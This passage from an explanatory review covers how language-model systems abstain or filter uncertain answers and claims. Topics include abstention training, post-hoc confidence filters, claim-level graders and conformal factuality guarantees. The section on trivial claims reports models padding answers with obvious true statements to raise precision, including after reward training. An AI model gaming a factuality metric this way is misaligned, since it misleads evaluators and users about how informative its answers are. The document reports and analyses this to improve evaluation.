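At a penalty of 0, the system with the check scored one or two points higher than the model alone, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the check at every penalty. However, they used a different procedure at that setting. Abstaining is pointless when errors have no penalty, so the system always answered, using a further call to pick the better of the two answers. The result shows that a system can turn abstention off when the rubric states that errors have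 no penalty, which a closed rubric doesn't allow, but it isn't evidence that abstaining can raise accuracy.

Each model ran at its default settings, so the test was also not a controlled comparison between models. There is some doubt about which version of GPT-5 it used. A copy of the instructions for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 and gives the same total cost as the article, $2,778.56.

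Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the more general objection that real users rarely state a threshold. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous, and a good assistant should account for the difference without a rubric. A closed rubric with suitable penalties for each question could test this, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is. The open rubric avoids that problem by measuring only whether the model can follow a stated threshold. This is still useful to an operator, who can put the threshold in the system's instructions even if users never mention one.

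### Training a model to abstain

If a model doesn't follow a stated threshold, the developer can train it to abstain. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this with labelled examples. As Zhang and colleagues describe this family of methods, the developer tests the model on the training questions, marks those it can't answer, and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. The testing takes a lot of computation, and the labels apply only to the version of the model tested, since some go out of date once further training teaches the model new facts.

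Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's replies as it learns. TruthRL (2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The error penalty is therefore 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5. RLCR trains the model to state a confidence, and the operator sets the threshold.

Changing the reward for abstaining should change how often the model answers. If the reward is *b*, the cost rule puts the threshold at (1 + *b*)/2. Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B at three values of *b*. They tested the models on TriviaQA, real search queries, and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The table averages coverage and selective risk over the nine pairings of model and question set.

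| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 55.4% | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 55.4% | 27.3% |

Average coverage hardly changed as the implied threshold fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In eight of the nine pairings, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage fell from 45.5% to 38.2% as abstaining became less rewarding, when it should have risen. Terven and colleagues' trained models were similarly insensitive to the threshold in the prompt.

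Zhang and colleagues cite other studies in which trained models settled into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates. In one of these, Che and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the vanishing of the training signals that could move the model out of this range. If that is right, choosing a better reward may not fix it. UCPO (2026) was meant to fix the problem by adjusting the value of an abstention during training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it had higher selective risk than TruthRL, though at a lower average coverage.

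### Comparing the two approaches at equal coverage

Changing a filter's threshold can give it almost any coverage, while a trained model has only one. Comparing the two by accuracy or hallucination rate can therefore mislead, as in the earlier example of models that answer 5% and 80% of questions. Zhang and colleagues first measure the trained model's coverage, then set the filter's threshold so that it answers the same share of questions. The one with the lower selective risk is better at that coverage.

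This comparison still doesn't explain why one approach wins. At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by choosing better answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by comparing each question's outcome with the starting model's answer. Let *r*₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* the coverage. The selective risk is

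*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) *G*_d.

*G*ₐ measures how much the method improves the answers given. It is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of answers given. *G*_d measures how well the method chooses which answers to withhold. It is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model had answered wrongly.

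Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two methods each answer 70. The first method is a filter, which withholds 30 answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Of the withheld answers, 24 are wrong, so *G*_d is 0.8. Sixteen wrong answers remain, for a selective risk of 16/70, or 23%. The second method is a trained model that also abstains on 24 questions the starting model got wrong, but it corrects five of the remaining wrong answers and gets one wrong that was previously right. That leaves 12 wrong answers, for a selective risk of 17%. Its abstentions are no better than the filter's, and its lower risk comes entirely from the net gain of four correct answers.

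Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for TruthRL. With no reward for abstaining, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions the starting model had got wrong. The semantic entropy filter on the starting model did about as well, at the 85% given earlier. But TruthRL also improved the answers, with an average *G*ₐ of 5.1 percentage points, so its selective risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the filter.

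The split is limited because it classifies every abstention by the starting model's answer. If the model learned a fact during training but abstained anyway, the abstention still counts as good. The formula for selective risk remains exact, but *G*_d doesn't fully describe how well the trained model assesses its own answers.

#### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If the advantage of abstention training comes mainly from better answers, a developer can train the model for accuracy alone and add a filter afterward. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". In their version, reinforcement learning gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer. A filter then withholds answers with low confidence scores.

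The table shows average selective risk over the nine pairings. Within each row, every method has the same coverage.

| Abstention-trained model | Average coverage | Its selective risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 55% | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
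| TruthRL, reward 0 | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 55% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no extra training. TAPS with a probe had lower average risk than all three training methods, by 1.5 percentage points compared with TruthRL, 8.1 compared with R-Tuning and 9.4 compared with UCPO.

The 1.5-point advantage over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. TAPS with a probe was 5.1 points better on that model. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse on average, and it did better in only 17 of the 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy, the average advantage over TruthRL was just 0.2 points. TAPS seems to roughly match the best of the three training methods, and it also lets the operator choose the coverage.

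Accuracy training is the better-supported part of the method. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points and lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the starting model using the same kind of filter. The average reduction was 3.6 points. Training often made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the gain in accuracy usually outweighed this. Averaged over the whole range of coverage, selective risk fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and score.

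Zhang and colleagues designed TAPS and ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent test would be useful. All three models have seven or eight billion parameters and answered short factual questions without documents to consult. It is still unclear whether the results hold for much larger models or for systems that search for evidence.

### Which approach to use

Stating the threshold in the prompt is the easiest method to try. It works with any model that accepts instructions and needs graded answers only for testing. The model can also take the conversation into account, such as whether the user mentioned that the question is for a pub quiz or for a patient's medication, which a score computed from the answer's tokens may not reflect. It can identify which part of the question it can't answer, or request clarification. Kalai and colleagues didn't test these possible advantages,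 and their results at high penalties are a reason not to rely on the prompt alone where errors have serious consequences.

Training a model to abstain suits a developer who controls the weights and needs only one level of caution. The trained model decides within a single reply, so it uses less computation than semantic entropy, which generates ten extra answers. However, a probe uses almost as little, so saving computation is a weak reason to avoid a filter when the developer has access to hidden states.

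An outside filter is the better choice for an operator who has to meet an error limit or serve uses with different stakes. If the selective risk on graded answers is 12% and the limit is 5%, the operator can raise the threshold. If the model itself decides when to decline, the developer would have to reword the prompt or retrain the model, then grade a new set of answers after each change.

A filter added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover the ones the model never gave. If the model answers 45% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage above 45%. A developer who plans to use a filter should therefore prompt the model to answer every question. Telling GPT-5-mini that errors had no penalty raised its coverage from 37% to 98.5%, so a filter could then set coverage anywhere up to 98.5%. Most of the added answers were wrong, so the system must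 also withhold an answer whenever the filter fails to return a score.

A developer can compare the two approaches on one set of graded questions:

1. Ask every question with open rubrics at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and record coverage and selective risk for each.
2. Check that coverage falls as the penalty rises. If it barely changes, the model isn't following the threshold.
3. Check that selective risk is below 50% at a penalty of 1, 25% at 3 and 10% at 9. A model that fails this test would score higher by never answering.
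4. Compute a confidence score for each answer from the run with no penalty. For each of the other penalties, keep the same number of answers as the model gave, starting with the highest scores, and compare the selective risk.

If the filter has clearly lower risk in the last step, the developer should use it. If the risks are about equal, the developer can choose the prompt because it is cheaper to run, or the filter because it is easier to adjust when the questions or the stakes change.

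## Scoring long answers claim by claim

A long answer, such as a biography or a research report, can mix true and false claims. If it makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system with a threshold of 0.9 for the whole text would withhold this answer, even though on average 19 of its 20 claims are true. To pass, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true, so a high threshold on whole texts rejects nearly every long answer.

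Most methods score claims, short statements that each give one piece of information, because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence and that 40% of the sentences were mixed in this way.

### Splitting, scoring and rejoining

The procedure has five steps, and a language model usually does the first, second and last:

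1. Split the text into claims.
2. Restore the context each claim needs, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Score each claim. The system can ask the model for its confidence, or generate the text several more times and count how many versions contain the claim.
4. Remove or hedge the claims at or below the threshold.
5. Rejoin the remaining claims without adding or losing any.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented scientist: "Anna Berg is a marine biologist. She was born in Bergen in 1961 and studied in Oslo. Her book about cod won a national prize." The table shows the claims with invented scores that we assume are calibrated.

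| Claim | Score | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg is a marine biologist | 0.97 | keep |
| Anna Berg was born in Bergen | 0.72 | remove |
| Anna Berg was born in 1961 | 0.55 | remove |
| Anna Berg studied in Oslo | 0.93 | keep |
| Anna Berg wrote a book about cod | 0.91 | keep |
| Anna Berg's book about cod won a national prize | 0.64 | remove |

The filtered text reads: "Anna Berg is a marine biologist who studied in Oslo and wrote a book about cod." The average claim score rises from 0.79 to 0.94. If the claims are independent, the chance that the whole text is true rises from 21% to 82%. That is still below 90%, although every remaining claim scored above 0.9. On average, the filter also removes 1.9 true claims and 1.1 false ones. This trade is worthwhile at an error penalty of 9 but not at 1.

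Hedging a claim or making it less specific loses less information than removing it. The system could write that Berg was "probably born in Bergen", or give only the decade if "the 1960s" scores above the threshold. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites work by Goren and colleagues in which less specific wording could do better than removing claims.

Models are fairly reliable at splitting a text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one claim misstated the original, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. A developer can also have the model list its claims before the answer is written. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, and the answer is then written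 from that list.

Claim scores share the weaknesses of the methods that produce them. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that calibrating each claim helped when answers mixed true and false claims, but failed on questions with false premises, where models reasoned confidently toward wrong conclusions.

### How graders check claims

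Calibrating the scores requires graded claims, and a long text rarely has a reference answer that covers every claim. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check every claim against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in the text.

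Min and colleagues built an automatic version that estimated a system's overall score with an error below 2%. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average, so the automatic version could still have mislabelled more than 2% of the claims.

LongFact, a set of prompts from 2024, extended such tests beyond biographies. Its grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits a text into claims, rewrites vague references, drops irrelevant claims and checks the rest with Google Search. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements.

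Song, Kim and Iyyer, in *VeriScore*, objected that FActScore and SAFE assume every claim is verifiable, which is false of opinions and advice. Their grader extracts only verifiable claims before searching for evidence. It is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5. If a text makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision = *S*/*T*, and recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1),

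where *K* is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of text. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. With *K* at 20, a reply that makes one correct claim has a precision of 1 but an F1@K of only 0.10.

#### How accurate the graders are

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore on 300 claims that two people had labelled independently. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

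Such errors can change a result greatly. VeriScore measured a precision of 35% for biographies by Llama 3.1 8B. If the audit's error rates applied to all those claims, about 57% would be true (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). A filter calibrated on such labels would remove too many claims.

Scores also depend on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. A true claim that the article doesn't mention counts as unsupported. Claim extraction varies between runs too. When run twice, VeriScore extracted identical claims from fewer than half of the texts.

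Other graders disagree even more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises users' comments. One automatic grader found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and another found 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both.

Experts can also mislabel claims. In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge labelled claims from AI-written research reports with 60.8% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of auditing. For *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed over 200 news claims that experts had marked true and an AI grader had marked false. In 60% of cases, the AI grader was right or the claim was ambiguous. One text said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Developers should therefore have people recheck disputed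 claims against the evidence rather than treat one expert's first label as final.

### Removing claims to reach a target

The filter in the Berg example limits the risk of each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead choose the threshold so that everything left in a text is correct with a stated probability, such as 80%. It takes three steps:

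1. Grade every claim in *n* calibration texts.
2. For each text, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If Berg's birth year and prize are false, this is 0.64, the score of the prize claim.
3. Sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest. For an allowed failure rate α, use the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 texts and a target of 80%, α is 0.2 and the position is 41. If new texts resemble the calibration texts, at least 80% of the time a new one will need a threshold no higher than the one at that position. The method counts whole texts, so it doesn't assume that claims are independent. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration texts, and with exactly 19 the system must use the highest of their thresholds.

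#### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They graded the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by how many of five extra samples contained it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

| Task | Fully correct before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
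|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Real search queries | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The filter removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than just removing all the claims from the hard ones. For example, it cut the journalist Michael Valpy's date of birth and award nominations from his profile but kept his career at The Globe and Mail.

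The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. In tests that used half of each dataset for calibration, the share of fully correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule that accepts only supported claims and rejects irrelevant and unverifiable ones.

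#### Later tests

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that answer from supplied documents. At high factuality targets, the filter often removed every claim. The usual measure counts an empty text as a success because it contains no false claims. If a filter empties 50 of 100 texts and leaves an error in ten of the others, 90% of all the texts are "factual", but only 80% of the 50 non-empty texts are. The paper therefore also reports how many texts keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough information to answer the question.

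The guarantee also failed when the claims differed from those used for calibration. With a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims, texts by Qwen3-4B could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct texts dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the results back to the target but left many more texts empty. The scores did not separate the false claims from the true ones, so only a very strict threshold could meet the target.

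A small entailment model of the kind used for grading scored claims as well as or better than language models asked for a confidence score, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation of one of them. Larger scoring models were not reliably better. For systems with trusted documents, a small entailment model is a sensible first choice.

Another follow-up addresses differences between topics. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, Cherian and colleagues (2024) extended the guarantee to groups of prompts.

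### Partly correct answers

Some uses don't require a text to be free of errors. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that "80% confident" in a long answer can mean either an 80% chance that everything is right or certainty that 80% of it is right. They replace the single number with a probability for each level of correctness, such as each rating from 0 to 5.

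If a model rates its own answer ten times and gives two 5s, five 4s and three 2s, the estimated probability that the answer deserves at least a 4 is 0.7. An operator sets two thresholds, a minimum rating and a minimum confidence that the answer deserves it. With thresholds of 4 and 0.6, the system gives this answer.

Huang and colleagues compared such self-ratings with a score based on how similar repeated answers are. They measured both with a version of expected calibration error, averaged over five models, with GPT-4 as the grader. On ambiguous factual questions, the error was 18% for similarity and 29% for self-rating. On news summaries, it was 65% for similarity and 15% for self-rating. A developer therefore has to choose the score for each task.

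Even the better scores only weakly predicted which answers were good. Across the four tasks, the highest correlation between expected and graded correctness was 0.47. A graded score also doesn't show where the errors are, so a reader who learns that a report is probably 90% correct still has to check all of it.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) test whether the text as a whole gives readers accurate beliefs. A reader sees the text, then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The text is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these probabilities are calibrated.

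A long answer can include doubtful claims if it states how likely they are. If a medical summary says that condition A is 60% likely and B is the main alternative, a doctor can plan for both. Removing the uncertain diagnosis would leave the doctor without a diagnosis, while stating it as fact could lead to the wrong treatment.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write this way in two stages. First, they sampled several paragraphs on each topic, had another model summarise them with confidence statements based on how often each claim occurred, and trained Llama 2 to imitate the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer after reading the model's text. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the reward is −0.51, and at 5% it is −3.00. As with RLCR, the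 expected reward is highest when the probabilities are accurate.

Readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's answers than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science questions. The model's confidence levels were also useful in biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. In one biography, it gave "75% confidence" that the engineer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren.

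Part of the gain in biographies came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. The instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results may differ for an expert who disagrees with the text. The method is also limited to measuring calibration on the questions the developer thought to ask.

### Claims that depend on each other

The figure of 36% for 20 claims assumes that errors are independent. If a model has confused two people with the same name, most of the biography may be wrong. With 20 claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0%, if every text contains exactly one false claim, to 95%, if the claims in each text are either all true or all false. Multiplying claim scores is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a whole text is correct, and a developer should measure that rate on whole texts.

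Claims can also depend on each other logically. Suppose the Berg paragraph had added that she gave the prize money to charity, and this claim scored 0.92. The filter would have kept it even though it removed the claim about the prize. The problem is worse in a proof, where a correct step is useless if the filter has removed the step before it.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) builds a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. In the tests, GPT-4o drew the graphs and had difficulty with long arguments. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) accepts filtering claims independently in biographies, but notes that the graph method for reasoning assumes the true dependencies are known, which may not be the case. For ordinary prose, a simpler safeguard is to remove a claim whenever the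 filter removes another claim that it mentions.

### Trivial claims

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certainly true. If six of ten claims about a scientist are right, precision is 60%. Adding ten true claims such as "she has colleagues" raises it to 80%, though the four wrong claims remain. *Core* (2024) describes this problem and a related one, in which a model repeats a safe fact in different words. To address both, it counts only claims that are informative and not duplicates.

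Training can produce the same effect. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with a reward based largely on supported claims, and 36% of its biographies contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. Such claims were also common in the other long texts. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the relevance grader removed were irrelevant.

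Very short answers also inflate precision. The model with the highest precision on biographies, 37%, averaged only 0.4 supported claims per text and had by far the lowest F1@K.

A confidence filter makes the problem worse because it keeps trivial claims, which get high scores, and removes specific ones. The developer should remove trivial and repeated claims before measuring precision, and report how many useful claims remain in each text.

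### True sentences that mislead

Removing claims from an answer can mislead the user, as one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to know which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. A user who wanted the American football player would get no sign that the name was ambiguous.

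The danger is greater when the filter removes a warning. Suppose an answer says that adults can take a drug twice a day (score 0.95) and that people with kidney disease should not take it (score 0.80). A threshold of 0.9 keeps the first claim and removes the second. The remaining claim may be true of most adults, but without the warning it is dangerous advice for people with kidney disease.

Precision can't detect omissions, and a grader may not check for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a grader that a company used on AI-written clinical notes. The instructions included a rule against flagging information that was in the conversation but missing from the note. A revised version of the instructions adds an error type for missing diagnoses, medications, allergies and other details that matter to the patient's care.

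Finding omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one by extracting facts from retrieved documents, then measures how many of the important ones the answer covers. The list will miss anything the documents lack, so for high-stakes subjects an expert should write the essential items. If an exception's confidence score is too low to include it, the system should also withhold the advice it qualifies, or send both to a person.
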